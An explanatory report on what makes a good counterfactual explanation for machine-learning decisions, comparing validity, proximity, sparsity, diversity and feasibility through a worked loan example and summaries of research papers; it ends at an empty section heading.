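# What Makes a Good Counterfactual Explanation: Validity, Proximity, Sparsity, Diversity and Feasibility, and How They Conflict

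## What a counterfactual explanation is and what is asked of it

A counterfactual explanation describes changes to the input that would have led a machine-learning model to give a different, specified output. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, the explanation might be "with an income of $50,000, you would have got the loan". Researchers have developed such explanations mainly for decisions about individual people in lending, hiring, university admissions, bail and medicine. The people affected usually cannot inspect the model and might learn little from it if they could.

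Many different changes would reverse any one decision, so every decision has many counterfactual explanations, and most of them are useless. Some require very large changes, some describe a person who could not exist, and some require a change nobody can make, such as a sixty-year-old becoming thirty. Much of the research is about which explanation to give.

A feature is one item of information about a case, such as income or debt. A classifier is a model that takes the values of all the features and assigns the case to one of a fixed set of classes, here "approve" and "deny". Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, define it as a function from all possible combinations of feature values to the classes, and they require that every class occur at least once. Some input therefore always receives the other decision, so a counterfactual exists, though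 it may be far from the case being explained. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the decision switches. The original case, x, is the input whose decision needs explaining. The counterfactual, c, is the proposed altered input, and a set of k counterfactuals is written c1 to ck.

Most later work starts from the definition in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). An explanation under this definition has two parts. The first is that the model returned score p because certain variables had certain values. The second is that it would have returned score p′ if those variables had had other values and all the rest had stayed the same. The paper's example is an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got it on £45,000.

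Wachter and colleagues took the idea from the philosophy of knowledge. Some philosophers hold that a person knows something only if the belief is "sensitive", meaning that the person would not believe it if it were false. Wachter and colleagues adapt this condition to explain beliefs. If S would not believe p were q false, then q explains why S believes p. A counterfactual explanation has this form, with the model in place of S. Such a statement describes only what S believes, which can be unfounded (their example is trusting someone for being a Capricorn), so producing one doesn't require knowing how income and creditworthiness are related in the world. This makes counterfactual explanations easier to produce, but it also means that one can be true of the model and still be bad advice.

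Of all the changes that would do, the 2017 definition prefers the smallest. The phrase for this is the "closest possible world", after the philosopher David Lewis, who analysed statements about what would have happened by looking at the imaginable worlds most like our own. For a classifier f and a desired decision y′, Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, write the task as follows:

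minimise d(x, c) subject to f(c) = y′

where d is some measure of the distance between the two inputs. The formula leaves d open, and a good deal hides there. Guidotti (2022), in *Counterfactual explanations and how to find them*, deliberately leaves "minimal" undefined in his own definition, because it can mean changing few features or changing the case little overall, and the two need not pick out the same counterfactual.

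### A loan with two features

A small example shows the difference. A bank approves a loan if income minus twice debt, both in thousands of dollars, is at least 20. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15 scores 10, so the bank denies the loan. The decision boundary is the line where income equals 20 plus twice debt. Approved applicants cluster around an income of 60 and a debt of 8.

Four candidate counterfactuals differ in how they change income and debt. Candidate A raises income to 50 and leaves debt unchanged. B cuts debt to 10 and leaves income unchanged. C changes both a little. D changes both a lot, reaching the middle of the approved cluster.

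Deciding which counterfactual is closest requires a measure of distance, and three are in common use. L0 is the number of changed features. L1 is the sum of the absolute changes. L2 is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L1 and L2 combine changes in different features, but a thousand dollars of debt may not be comparable with a thousand dollars of income. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance of its values from their median. Here the MAD is 10 for income and 4 for debt, and the table gives L1 and L2 after this division.

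| Candidate | Income | Debt | Score | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 15 | 20 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 40 | 10 | 20 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| C | 46.1 | 13.05 | 20 | 2 | 1.10 | 0.78 |
| D | 60 | 8 | 44 | 2 | 3.75 | 2.66 |

In C, income rises by 6.1 (0.61 of its MAD) and debt falls by 1.95 (0.49 of its MAD). The L1 distance is the sum of these scaled changes, 1.10, and the L2 distance is the square root of the sum of their squares, 0.78. A is the closest candidate by L1 and C by L2, while A and B tie on L0. The "closest possible world" depends on the choice of distance, even with two features and a straight boundary.

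### What the explanation is for

Wachter and colleagues proposed that an explanation could help the person affected by a decision understand why it came out as it did, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what would have to change for a better result next time. They read the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, as containing no legally binding right to an explanation, and proposed counterfactuals as something companies could offer anyway, without explaining the model's inner workings or giving away trade secrets.

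The three purposes favour different counterfactuals. If the purpose is understanding, a short explanation is better. A and B each change one number and can be stated in one sentence, while C has the applicant earning 6.1 more and owing 1.95 less, which is closer by one measure but harder to take in. Whether the applicant could make the change hardly matters for this purpose, and the most informative explanation may be one that nobody could act on. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score, then computed what changes would have given each of five students an average predicted grade. For both of the black students among the five, the counterfactual changed the student's race as well as the exam score. That is useless as advice, but it is evidence that the prediction depended on race.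 Guidotti notes more generally that counterfactuals that alter unchangeable features can expose bias in a decision system. However, Wachter and colleagues warn that an explanation that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because each counterfactual covers only some of the things the decision depended on.

Someone who wants to contest a decision needs to know which entries in the file to check. The GDPR lets people correct inaccurate data about themselves, but by Wachter and colleagues' account it does not oblige a company to tell them which data influenced the decision, and the file may run to tens of thousands of items. If the bank has recorded the applicant's debt as 15 when the true figure is 10, B is the most useful explanation because it shows that the error decided the case. Whether the applicant could pay off 5 of debt is again irrelevant. It also doesn't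 matter that in real life a change in debt might come with a change in income, because a clerical error in one field leaves the others as they were. Wachter and colleagues give this as one reason for treating the features as independent.

Using a counterfactual to change a future decision raises issues that don't matter for the first two purposes. The applicant has to be able to make the change, and the change may affect other features. The model also has to stay the same until the next decision. Wachter and colleagues limited their claim to models that vary little over time or that the company freezes for the individual, and they suggested that a lender could promise by contract to honour a counterfactual that the applicant meets within a set period.

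*A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) goes further and splits the applicant's question in two: what profile would have got the loan, and what actions would have led to that profile? ("Recourse" is the usual word for a person's ability to reverse an unfavourable automated decision.) Knowing the model is enough to answer the first question. Answering the second also requires knowing how the features cause one another, which observational data cannot establish without further assumptions. Candidate A answers only the first question. It doesn't show how a person earning 40 could come to earn 50, or how that would affect their debt.

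Not everyone accepts all three purposes. *FACE* (2019), in which Poyiadzi and colleagues introduced a method for finding counterfactuals along realistic paths, holds that the aim is for the person to try to make the change. This view is narrower than the 2017 paper's, and it would make a counterfactual about race a bad one. Some disagreements about what makes a counterfactual good therefore come from disagreements about its purpose.

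### Five properties and where they came from

Most of the literature asks for five properties, under one name or another:

- Validity: the counterfactual receives the desired decision from the model.
- Proximity: it lies close to the original case under a chosen distance.
- Sparsity: it changes few features.
- Feasibility: the change could really happen, and happen for this person.
- Diversity: when there are several counterfactuals, they differ from one another.

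All four loan candidates are valid. Only A and B are sparse, and they also make a diverse pair, since one calls for earning more and the other for owing less. D is the only candidate that resembles the people the bank usually approves, but it is by far the most distant.

This list of properties accumulated over time and was not derived from first principles. Wachter and colleagues, writing in 2017, said the closest earlier work was by Martens and Provost on classifying documents, which looked for words to remove from a web page so that a classifier would stop labelling it "adult". Wachter and colleagues made closeness the centre of their definition, and preferred L1 distance partly because it tends to leave most features unchanged. They raised most of the other properties only as remarks in the text. They noted that a single counterfactual may point to something the person cannot alter when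 other changes would have worked, and recommended offering a diverse set. They mentioned that some features are easier to change than others. They also concluded from adversarial perturbations, the tiny alterations to an image that make a classifier mislabel it, that coming from a *possible* world matters at least as much as coming from a close one. However, the formula they optimised has only two terms, one for reaching the target score and one for distance.

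Two years later, Sokol and Flach (2019) wrote in *Desiderata for Interpretability* that a consensus on the desired properties of explanations was only emerging. In *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020) then shifted the emphasis to feasibility and diversity, the two properties they look for in a good set of counterfactuals. They argue that the more the options differ, the better the chance that the person can act on at least one. But diversity alone would favour counterfactuals that change many features by large amounts, so it has to be balanced against feasibility. Proximity and sparsity, which were central to the earlier definition, became aspects of feasibility. Mothilal and colleagues credit Russell, in separate work on linear classifiers, with recognising the importance of diversity before them.

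Surveys turned these requirements into checklists, which at first differed. Verma and colleagues, reviewing 39 papers, listed validity, actionability, sparsity, closeness to the training data and respect for causal relations, but not diversity. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chou, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) included diversity but omitted validity, perhaps because something that doesn't change the decision is hardly a counterfactual.

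By 2025, papers proposing new methods could treat this list of properties as standard. *ACE* (2025) takes validity, sparsity, proximity, actionability, diversity, plausibility and scalability from earlier literature. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) uses nearly the same set but calls validity "correctness". The properties still conflict, however. In his benchmark, Guidotti found no method that guaranteed all the properties he tested, and Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, describes many of the measures in use as poorly aligned and even contradictory.

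### Three words that authors use differently

"Feasibility", "plausibility" and "actionability" are the most confusing terms across these papers because their meanings vary. Mothilal and colleagues use "feasibility" broadly to cover proximity, sparsity, the user's own constraints and causal relations. *FACE* applies the word both to the counterfactual and to the path from the original case to it. Chou and colleagues use "plausibility" for the rule that a counterfactual must not change features such as race or gender, which most others call actionability. Karimi and colleagues call an input plausible if it fits the distribution of the training data.

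*A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events* (2020) distinguishes feasible changes from actionable ones, giving the example that adding twenty years to the age of an already old applicant is feasible but not actionable. *Longitudinal Counterfactuals* (2024) similarly distinguishes what is plausible for somebody from what is "achievable" for the person concerned. Amgoud and Cooper use "feasibility" in a formal sense that has nothing to do with effort or realism. They call an explanation feasible if it consists of values that the original case already has, and so identifies the part of the case to change.

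This report uses feasibility as an umbrella term for three requirements. Actionability means that the counterfactual changes only features the person can change, and only in possible directions. Plausibility, which some papers call data support, means that the counterfactual resembles cases that occur in the data. Causal consistency means that the changes respect how features affect one another, so a counterfactual that adds a degree must also add the years it takes to earn one. A counterfactual can meet one requirement but not another. For example, D is plausible because it sits among the approved applicants, but it is not actionable for someone who cannot earn another $20,000 a year.

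## Validity: does the change alter the model's decision?

Validity comes first among the five properties because an input that doesn't get the desired decision just describes another applicant the model would reject, however close or realistic it is. The other four properties only help in choosing among valid inputs.

The test for validity depends on what the model outputs. If the model assigns classes, c is valid when f(c) = y′. If it produces a score s(c) and the lender approves every score of at least t, c is valid when s(c) ≥ t. Sometimes the score must fall within a range, and the condition becomes l ≤ s(c) ≤ u. Suppose the bank in the loan example offers its standard loan to applicants who score between 20 and 30, and a premium loan to those who score higher. For someone asking about the standard loan, A, B and C are valid because they each score 20, but D is not because it scores 44.

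Wachter and colleagues require a counterfactual to reach a specified score, p′, rather than any score within a range. In their law school example, the target was the average first-year grade. Two of the five students already had predictions above it, so their counterfactuals described weaker students. For one of them, the entrance exam score fell from 48 to 33.1. This correctly shows what would have produced an average grade, but few students would want to know that.

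### Measuring validity

Mothilal and colleagues measure the validity of a set of counterfactuals as

validity = (number of distinct valid counterfactuals returned) / k

where k is the number requested. Duplicates don't count because a search can arrive at the same point again and again. A method that returned candidate A four times would otherwise score 100% while giving the applicant a single option. If it returned A twice, B once and a fourth input that the bank would still reject, its validity would be 2/4, or 50%. Dividing by the number requested also lowers the score of a method that comes back with too few.

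Mothilal and colleagues compared several methods on 500 random test cases. Their own method, which rewards diversity, reached nearly 100% validity on all four datasets for every number of counterfactuals requested. Methods without such a reward could find one valid counterfactual, but their validity fell as more were requested. The hardest dataset was COMPAS, which covers bail applicants in the United States and has only one continuous feature, the number of prior offences. When ten counterfactuals were requested for COMPAS, most of those from the next best method were duplicates or invalid. A low validity score can therefore come from duplicates as well as from a failure to change the decision.

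Other researchers ask for one counterfactual per case and report the share of cases in which it works. This figure isn't comparable with the set measure. A

 score of 50% on the set measure could mean that everyone gets half the options they asked for, but with one counterfactual per case it means that half the people get no counterfactual that works.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, applied the per-case measure to counterfactuals that language models wrote to explain their own predictions. They asked each of seven models from 2024 and 2025 to make a prediction, such as whether a person of a given age and education earns more than $50,000, and then to revise the input so that its prediction would be the opposite. To test validity, they gave the revised input to the same model in a fresh conversation, where the earlier answer could not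 influence it. They also collected each model's predictions for every possible combination of feature values to find its decision boundary and the nearest valid counterfactual to each input.

Without further instructions, the models almost always produced valid counterfactuals, but mostly by changing far too much. OpenAI's o3 reached 100% validity on all three datasets, but its counterfactuals were further from the original than the nearest valid one by 16%, 42% and 50% of the dataset's full span. When asked to describe a house worth over $1.5 million, it chose the largest possible value for every feature in 46% of cases. When Mayne and colleagues asked for the smallest change that would work, average validity on the income data fell from 97.14% to 36.30%. Unstable predictions explain little of this drop. For one model, the researchers reworded the income prediction task in 50 ways, and 91.4%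 of the invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under every wording.

A method can easily achieve high validity if it ignores distance, so a validity figure means little without a distance figure beside it.

### How validity enters a search

Most methods find counterfactuals by minimising a formula, and the formula has to express validity somehow. Wachter and colleagues use a squared loss:

λ (f(c) − y′)² + d(x, c)

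Here f(c) is a numerical output, such as a probability, and y′ is the exact target value. The first term grows as the output moves away from y′ in either direction, and λ sets how much that term counts relative to distance. In practice they solve the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the output is close enough to y′.

Mothilal and colleagues object that a valid counterfactual only has to get past the threshold, which is typically a probability of 0.5. If the target is 1, the squared loss keeps rewarding larger changes long after the decision has switched. They use a hinge loss instead:

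max(0, 1 − z · logit(f(c)))

The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is 0 at p = 0.5. The sign z is 1 if the desired class is 1, and −1 if it is 0. For a desired class of 1, the loss shrinks as the logit rises and reaches zero at a logit of 1, where p is about 0.73. Above that, the loss stays at zero, so only the distance term matters.

The loan example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose the bank's model gives a probability of repayment whose logit is (score − 20)/10. The probability is 0.5 at a score of 20, where approval begins, and 0.27 for the original applicant. With the L1 distance used earlier, minimizing either loss changes only income, because changing income raises the score more per unit of distance than changing debt does. The table gives the resulting income for each loss.

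| Weight λ | Squared loss, target 1 | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 60 |
| 100 | 75 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 88 | 60 |

The bank would approve the loan at an income of 50, but minimizing the squared loss requires a higher and higher income as λ rises, because the probability approaches 1 without reaching it. Mothilal and colleagues saw a similar effect with a loss based on the absolute difference from the target, which could push features to their extreme values. The effect stopped when they used the hinge loss.

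Keeping the squared loss and moving the target to 0.5 instead fails in the loan example for a different reason. The squared loss is almost flat near the target, while the distance term still favours points closer to the original case. For any finite λ, the best solution therefore stops just short of the boundary, and the bank still rejects it. The margin in the hinge loss prevents this, but it requires the applicant to have another $10,000 of income.

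Both losses treat validity as a penalty, which the search can trade against the other terms in the formula. If λ is below 1 in the loan example, each step reduces the weighted hinge loss by less than it increases the distance, so the formula's best solution is the original case, with the decision unchanged. Even with a suitable weight, the search can fail. The formula can have several low points, and a search that moves downhill step by step may settle in one where the decision hasn't changed. Mothilal and colleagues stop their search after at most 5,000 steps and acknowledge that it may not always reach the desired decision.

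Verma and colleagues' formula, given earlier, instead makes validity a hard constraint, which rules out every invalid input. For the loan applicant, using L1 distance, it gives candidate A at an income of exactly 50. Raising λ, as Wachter and colleagues do, approximates this constraint.

A hard constraint can leave no solution. If the applicant can raise income only to 45 and cut debt only to 14, the best available score is 17 and no valid counterfactual exists. A constrained search then returns nothing, while a penalised search may still return an income of 45 and a debt of 14. The empty result is more useful, because an applicant who acted on the penalised result would make the changes and be turned down again. Any method that uses a penalty therefore needs a final check against the model before anyone sees its output.

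### Changing one case or every case

So far, validity has concerned one person whose other features stay the same. But a reader could easily take "with an income of $50,000, you would have got the loan" as a general rule. Amgoud and Cooper separate these two readings, treating an explanation as a set of feature values, such as "income 50". The set is weakly valid if putting those values into the original case changes its class. It is strongly valid if no case with those values belongs to the original class.

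Their example is a classifier that decides where to take a friend, given the temperature and the friend's favourite activity.

| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | beach | beach | beach |
| Mild | mountain | cinema | cinema |
| Freezing | cinema | cinema | mountain |

On a freezing day, a friend who likes reading goes to the cinema. If the friend liked skiing instead, they would go to the mountain, so changing "reading" to "skiing" is weakly valid. It is not strongly valid, because on a mild day a friend who likes skiing also goes to the cinema. Changing "freezing" to "hot" is strongly valid, because nobody goes to the cinema on a hot day.

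In the loan example, "income 50" is only weakly valid because an applicant with that income and a debt of 20 scores 10, and the bank refuses the loan. This matters if the applicant's debt grows while they are working to raise their income, or if they pass the advice to a friend.

Amgoud and Cooper prove that no method can combine strong validity, which looks preferable, with two other modest requirements in every case. The first, which they call Success, is that the method always returns at least one explanation. The second, Novelty, is that the explanation repeats no values from the original case.

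One specially chosen classifier is enough for the proof. Feature a can be 0 or 1, and feature b can be 0, 1 or 2. The classifier outputs 1 only when a = 0 and b = 1, and 0 for the other five combinations. The original case is a = 1, b = 1, so its class is 0.

Changing a to 0 would put the case in class 1, so "a = 0" is weakly valid. It isn't strongly valid, because the case a = 0, b = 0 also fits that description but belongs to class 0. A strongly valid explanation must exclude every case in class 0, and only the full description "a = 0 and b = 1" does. But b = 1 was already true of the original case, so this explanation breaks Novelty. The method has to repeat an old value, accept weak validity or return nothing.

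The loan applicant faces a similar choice. "Income 50 and debt 15" is strongly valid because it specifies both features, but the debt of 15 is not new. Candidate C, with an income of 46.1 and a debt of 13.05, is strongly valid and entirely new, but only because it changes both features. When there are more features and only one or two change, another case can often have the same new values and still get the old decision, so strong validity tends to conflict with sparsity.

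Weak validity is compatible with both Success and Novelty. Amgoud and Cooper show that the usual methods, which look for the closest input with a different decision, all belong to the family that guarantees only weak validity. Weak validity is often enough for an individual applicant if the explanation also states what must stay the same.

Amgoud and Cooper's framework also covers explanations that give the old values instead of the new ones. On a mild day, a friend who likes climbing goes to the mountain, and any other temperature would have changed the plan. "If it had not been mild" is therefore a complete explanation without a list of the alternatives. They think people would prefer these explanations because they are short. Some cases have no such explanation, including a freezing day when the friend likes reading.

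Explanations of this kind satisfy the axiom they call "Feasibility", in the special sense mentioned earlier. Their theorem also lists Success, Feasibility and Weak Validity as incompatible, because putting a case's own values back into it leaves the case, and therefore the decision, unchanged. This does not show that no method can always offer people achievable changes that work.

### Acceptance and improvement

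Even a strongly valid counterfactual only describes a change in the model's output. Suppose the loan applicant follows candidate B by borrowing 5 from a relative and using it to pay down the recorded debt. The bank's file now shows a debt of 10 and the model approves the loan, but the applicant still owes as much as before.

In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) call a favourable prediction "acceptance" and a favourable change in the thing being predicted "improvement". Acceptance without improvement is "gaming". In their example, a hospital uses a model to estimate whether visitors have Covid, partly from their symptoms. Taking cough drops may change the prediction, but it doesn't cure an infection, because the symptoms that help the model predict infection are effects of it, not causes.

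Their method, ICR, replaces the validity constraint with one on improvement:

minimise cost(a, x) subject to P(Y = 1 after action a, given x) ≥ γ

Here a is an action, Y = 1 is the favourable real state, such as being free of infection or able to repay, and γ is the confidence required. The method recommends only actions on causes of Y, since nothing else can change Y. If the model's score for people who have acted matches, on average, their real chance of improvement, then the probability of acceptance is at least (γ − t)/(1 − t), where t is the decision threshold. With γ at 0.95 and t at 0.5, this lower bound is 0.9.

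König and colleagues tested this on simulated people, for whom they could calculate the true effect of every action. The table compares ordinary counterfactual explanations with the version of ICR tailored to the individual, at a required confidence of 0.95. Costs can be compared only within a setting.

| Setting | Method | Acceptance | Improvement | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features are causes | Counterfactual | 1.00 | 0.41 | 3.08 |
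| | ICR | 1.00 | 0.95 | 4.08 |
| Programming skill | Counterfactual | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.34 |
| | ICR | 0.98 | 0.98 | 11.23 |
| Covid infection | Counterfactual | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| | ICR | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.97 |

In the skill setting, an employer's model uses education and experience, which cause skill, and activity on the code-sharing site GitHub, which reflects it. The counterfactual explanations recommended only changes to applicants' GitHub profiles, such as adding more commits (saved code changes). Every applicant who made these changes was accepted, but none became more skilled. ICR recommended getting a degree or gaining experience.

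The zeros depend partly on the study's design. König and colleagues set the cost of a commit at 0.0001 and the cost of a step in education at 5, so gaming the model cost almost nothing. The results show what happens when a model relies on something easy to fake, but not how often real lenders' models do so.

In the first setting, only 41% of those who followed a counterfactual improved. Gaming can't explain this, because every feature in that setting is a cause. A likely reason is that the closest valid counterfactual lies at the decision boundary, where the model's predicted chance of a good outcome is about one half. König and colleagues give this explanation for a related method that scored similarly. In the loan example, an applicant who follows candidate A reaches only a 50% probability of repayment.

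König and colleagues argue that advice should aim to improve applicants, for the sake of both sides. If the advice doesn't improve them, a lender that promises to honour it has made what they call a "binding commitment to misclassification". Without that promise, applicants may follow the advice and still be refused once the lender updates its model. In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) found that the advice itself can cause this. In a college admissions simulation, acceptance fell by nearly 80% after many applicants had followed the advice and the model had been retrained.

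The case for improvement is strong where the model predicts something that matters and the applicant can affect it. But improvement takes the applicant more effort than gaming, since a degree is more work than a few commits. According to the 2022 paper, gaming may also be justified against a model whose task is morally questionable. ICR also requires knowledge of how the features and the outcome cause one another, which is rarely available. An organisation could instead make its model rely less on features that are easy to game, but those features often predict well, so the model would become less accurate.

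Improvement is also the wrong test for someone who wants to contest a decision, because they may need a counterfactual that nobody could act on. The 2022 paper gives the example of a person refused entry to an event because the model associates their country of origin with Covid. Advice to get vaccinated might reduce the person's risk, but it would hide the reason for the refusal.

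## Proximity: how far is the counterfactual from the original case?

Most methods prefer valid counterfactuals that are close to the original case. Measuring closeness means adding up changes in different features, and the total is meaningful only if the features share a scale. In the loan example, A raises income by 10 and B cuts debt by 5, both in thousands of dollars, so B is closer without scaling. If the bank recorded debt in dollars and income in thousands, B's change would be 5,000 and A would be closer, even though the applicant's options would be the same.

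An overview by DFKI, a German research centre for AI, lists more than half a dozen distances in use and notes that the choice significantly affects the results. Anyone who uses one to give advice also makes an assumption, usually unstated, about which changes take the most effort.

### Scaling by spread

The L1 distance divided by the median absolute deviation is

d(x, c) = Σj |xj − cj| / MADj

where j runs over the features. Wachter and colleagues offered it as a sensible first choice, to be refined for each task. They preferred the MAD to the standard deviation because extreme values barely affect it. For example, if five applicants earn 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70, the MAD is 10 and the standard deviation is 14. If the last one earns 1,000 instead, the MAD is still 10, but the standard deviation is 382, and a raise of 10 would hardly register on that scale.

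Dividing by the MAD solves the problem of units. Russell, in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019), calls the result scale-free "in some limited sense", because multiplying a feature by a constant doesn't change which counterfactual is closest. Replacing income with its logarithm could still change which one is closest. The formula is also undefined when more than half of applicants have the same value for a feature, such as zero missed payments, because the MAD is then zero.

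Using this distance to measure effort assumes that features are easier to change when people differ widely on them. It also assumes that each extra thousand dollars takes as much effort as the last, and that the total effort is the sum of the effort for each feature.

The L2 distance, scaled in the same way, is

d(x, c) = √( Σj ((xj − cj) / sj)² )

where sj is a measure of spread, such as the MAD or the standard deviation. Squaring makes one large change count for more than several small ones with the same total, so the L2 distance assumes that spreading the effort over many features makes it easier.

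This difference explains why A is the closest loan candidate under L1 and C is the closest under L2. Raising income by one MAD (10) adds 10 points to the score, while cutting debt by one MAD (4) adds 8. Changing income alone therefore gives the smallest L1 distance. Splitting the change between income and debt gives a smaller L2 distance, and no point on the decision boundary is closer than C under L2.

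### The law-school experiment

Wachter and colleagues showed how much the distance matters using their law-school model, a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons each. Its inputs included race, coded as 0 for white and 1 for black, and the LSAT entrance exam score. Its predictions were on a scale where 0 is the average, which was the target for all five students.

They used three distances: the unscaled squared L2 distance, a version that divides each squared change by the feature's standard deviation, and the L1 distance divided by MAD. They first let race take any value. Then they ran the search once with race held at 0 and once with race held at 1, and said they kept the closer result.

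The table shows two of the students. The white student began with a grade average of 3.7, an LSAT score of 48.0 and a prediction of 0.54. The black student began with 3.3, 28.0 and −0.77. Each entry gives the counterfactual's grade average, LSAT score and race, in that order.

| Student | Distance | Race free to vary | Race held at 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Unscaled L2 | 3.5, 47.9, 0.9 | −1.6, 45.9, 0 |
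| | Scaled L2 | 3.5, 39.5, 0.4 | 3.5, 33.1, 0 |
| | L1 / MAD | 3.7, 33.5, 0.0 | 3.7, 32.4, 0 |
| Black | Unscaled L2 | 3.5, 28.1, −0.3 | 5.3, 28.9, 0 |
| | Scaled L2 | 3.5, 39.8, 0.4 | 3.4, 33.4, 0 |
| | L1 / MAD | 3.3, 34.4, 0.1 | 3.3, 33.5, 0 |

American grade averages usually run from 0 to 4, so −1.6 and 5.3 are impossible, as is the 8.4 in another student's counterfactual. Grades vary over a much smaller range than LSAT scores, so even an absurd change in grades adds little to the unscaled distance. For the white student, moving to a grade average of −1.6 and an LSAT score of 45.9 gives a squared distance of 5.3² + 2.1² = 32.5. Lowering only the LSAT score, to 32.4, gives 15.6² = 243, more than seven times as much.

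Scaling brought the grades back to realistic values. With L1 divided by MAD, the grade averages of all five students did not change, and most of the change was in the LSAT score. The white student's explanation now mentioned only an LSAT score of 32.4.

Scaling did not remove the meaningless values for race. With race free to vary, the scaled L2 distance still produced a race of 0.4 for both students, and the L1 distance produced 0.1 for the black student. Wachter and colleagues note that limiting race to values between 0 and 1 would rule out the negative values but not the fractions. Only holding race at 0 or 1 solved the problem, and that restricts the search regardless of the distance used.

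Two details complicate the experiment. When race was allowed to vary, the search for the white student reached the target by moving race to 0.9 and changing almost nothing else. A counterfactual with race at 1 should therefore have been much closer than one with a grade average of −1.6, yet the paper reports the second. The scaled L2 formula, as printed, also divides a squared change by the standard deviation rather than the variance, so changing a feature's units still changes its weight. The experiment is good evidence that a carelessly chosen distance gives absurd explanations, but it covers only five students and one small network, so it can't show which distance is best.

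### Categories

Many features are categories, such as type of job or home ownership, and have no natural distance between their values. Gower distance handles numbers and categories together. Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2023) use it in *counterfactuals*, a paper on their software package of the same name:

d(x, c) = (1/p) Σj δj

Here p is the number of features. For a numerical feature, δj is |xj − cj| / Rj, where Rj is the feature's largest value in the data minus its smallest. For a categorical feature, δj is 1 if the value changes and 0 if it doesn't. The total lies between 0 and 1 for values within the observed ranges. Mayne and colleagues used this distance to measure how far language models overshot the nearest valid counterfactual.

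Gower distance assumes that crossing the whole observed range takes the same effort for every numerical feature, so it is sensitive to extreme values. Suppose the bank's applicants have incomes from 20 to 120 and debts from 0 to 40. Candidate A then has a Gower distance of (10/100)/2 = 0.05. If one new applicant has an income of 1,020, A's distance falls to 0.005, although A's raise is as hard to get as before.

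Gower distance also treats any change of category as equal to crossing the whole range of a numeric feature. Suppose the bank adds two features, whether the applicant has a degree and what kind of phone contract they have. With four features, A's raise has a distance of 0.025, while getting a degree and switching to a different kind of phone contract each have a distance of 0.25.

Mothilal and colleagues also count every change of category as 1, though they acknowledge that getting a new degree is harder than most other changes. They considered distances based on how common each category is, but objected that frequency may have little to do with difficulty. The What-If Tool, a program for exploring models, uses one such distance. When a category changes, the distance is the probability that two random cases from the data share a value for that feature. If 90% of applicants have a monthly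 phone contract and 10% prepay, two random applicants match with probability 0.82. If half have a degree, they match on that with probability 0.50, so changing phone contract counts as a bigger step than getting a degree.

A combined distance also has to weight numerical features against categorical ones. *CERTIFAI* (2019), another method for generating counterfactuals, weights the two parts by the number of features of each kind. In a German credit dataset that Mothilal and colleagues used, 15 of the 20 features are categorical, so the categorical part would get three quarters of the weight. Mothilal and colleagues instead report the two parts separately. Their search minimises a distance computed with every feature scaled to lie between 0 and 1, but the distances they report for numerical features use the MAD.

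### Percentiles

A different approach is to count how many people the applicant would have to overtake. Let Qj(v) be the share of the population whose value for feature j is at most v. The two usual measures are

total percentile shift = Σj |Qj(cj) − Qj(xj)|

maximum percentile shift = maxj |Qj(cj) − Qj(xj)|

Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, use the total as a baseline measure of how attainable a counterfactual is, and the maximum as a measure of how difficult its hardest change is. Using the total assumes that passing the same share of people takes the same effort at any point in any feature's distribution. Using the maximum also assumes that the smaller changes take no extra effort.

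For the loan example, suppose incomes of 40, 46.1 and 50 are at the 37th, 53rd and 63rd percentiles, and debts of 10, 13.05 and 15 are at the 37th, 57th and 69th. The table compares the candidates on all five distances, using the two original features and the ranges given above for Gower distance.

| Candidate | L1 / MAD | L2 / MAD | Gower | Total shift | Maximum shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
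| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.050 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| B | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.063 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| C | 1.10 | 0.78 | 0.055 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

A is closest on the three distances that add up the changes, and C is closest on the two that are smaller when the changes are spread out. B is never the closest, although it may be the easiest option for someone with savings.

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019) proposed the maximum percentile shift in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* as a way to audit models. If the lowest possible value for a person is 0.25, they can't reverse the decision without moving some feature by at least 25 percentiles. In one test, they trained a credit model on 112,500 people and a second model on the same data without the 14,380 people under 35. For the median young adult whom the model turned down, the required shift was 14 percentiles under the first model and 66 under the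 second. Because both models are measured on the same scale, the comparison is informative even if percentiles measure effort poorly, but using that scale to advise one person is riskier.

Ustun and colleagues say that their default treats every feature as equally hard to change, and suggest that an expert could adjust it. They also address another weakness, which is that moving from the 50th to the 55th percentile of income counts the same as moving from the 90th to the 95th. For lists of suggested changes, they compare the share of people above the applicant before and after the change, and use the logarithm of the ratio. The size of this logarithm is ln(0.50/0.45) = 0.11 for the move from the 50th percentile and ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.69 for the move from the 90th.

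### Why the data cannot measure effort

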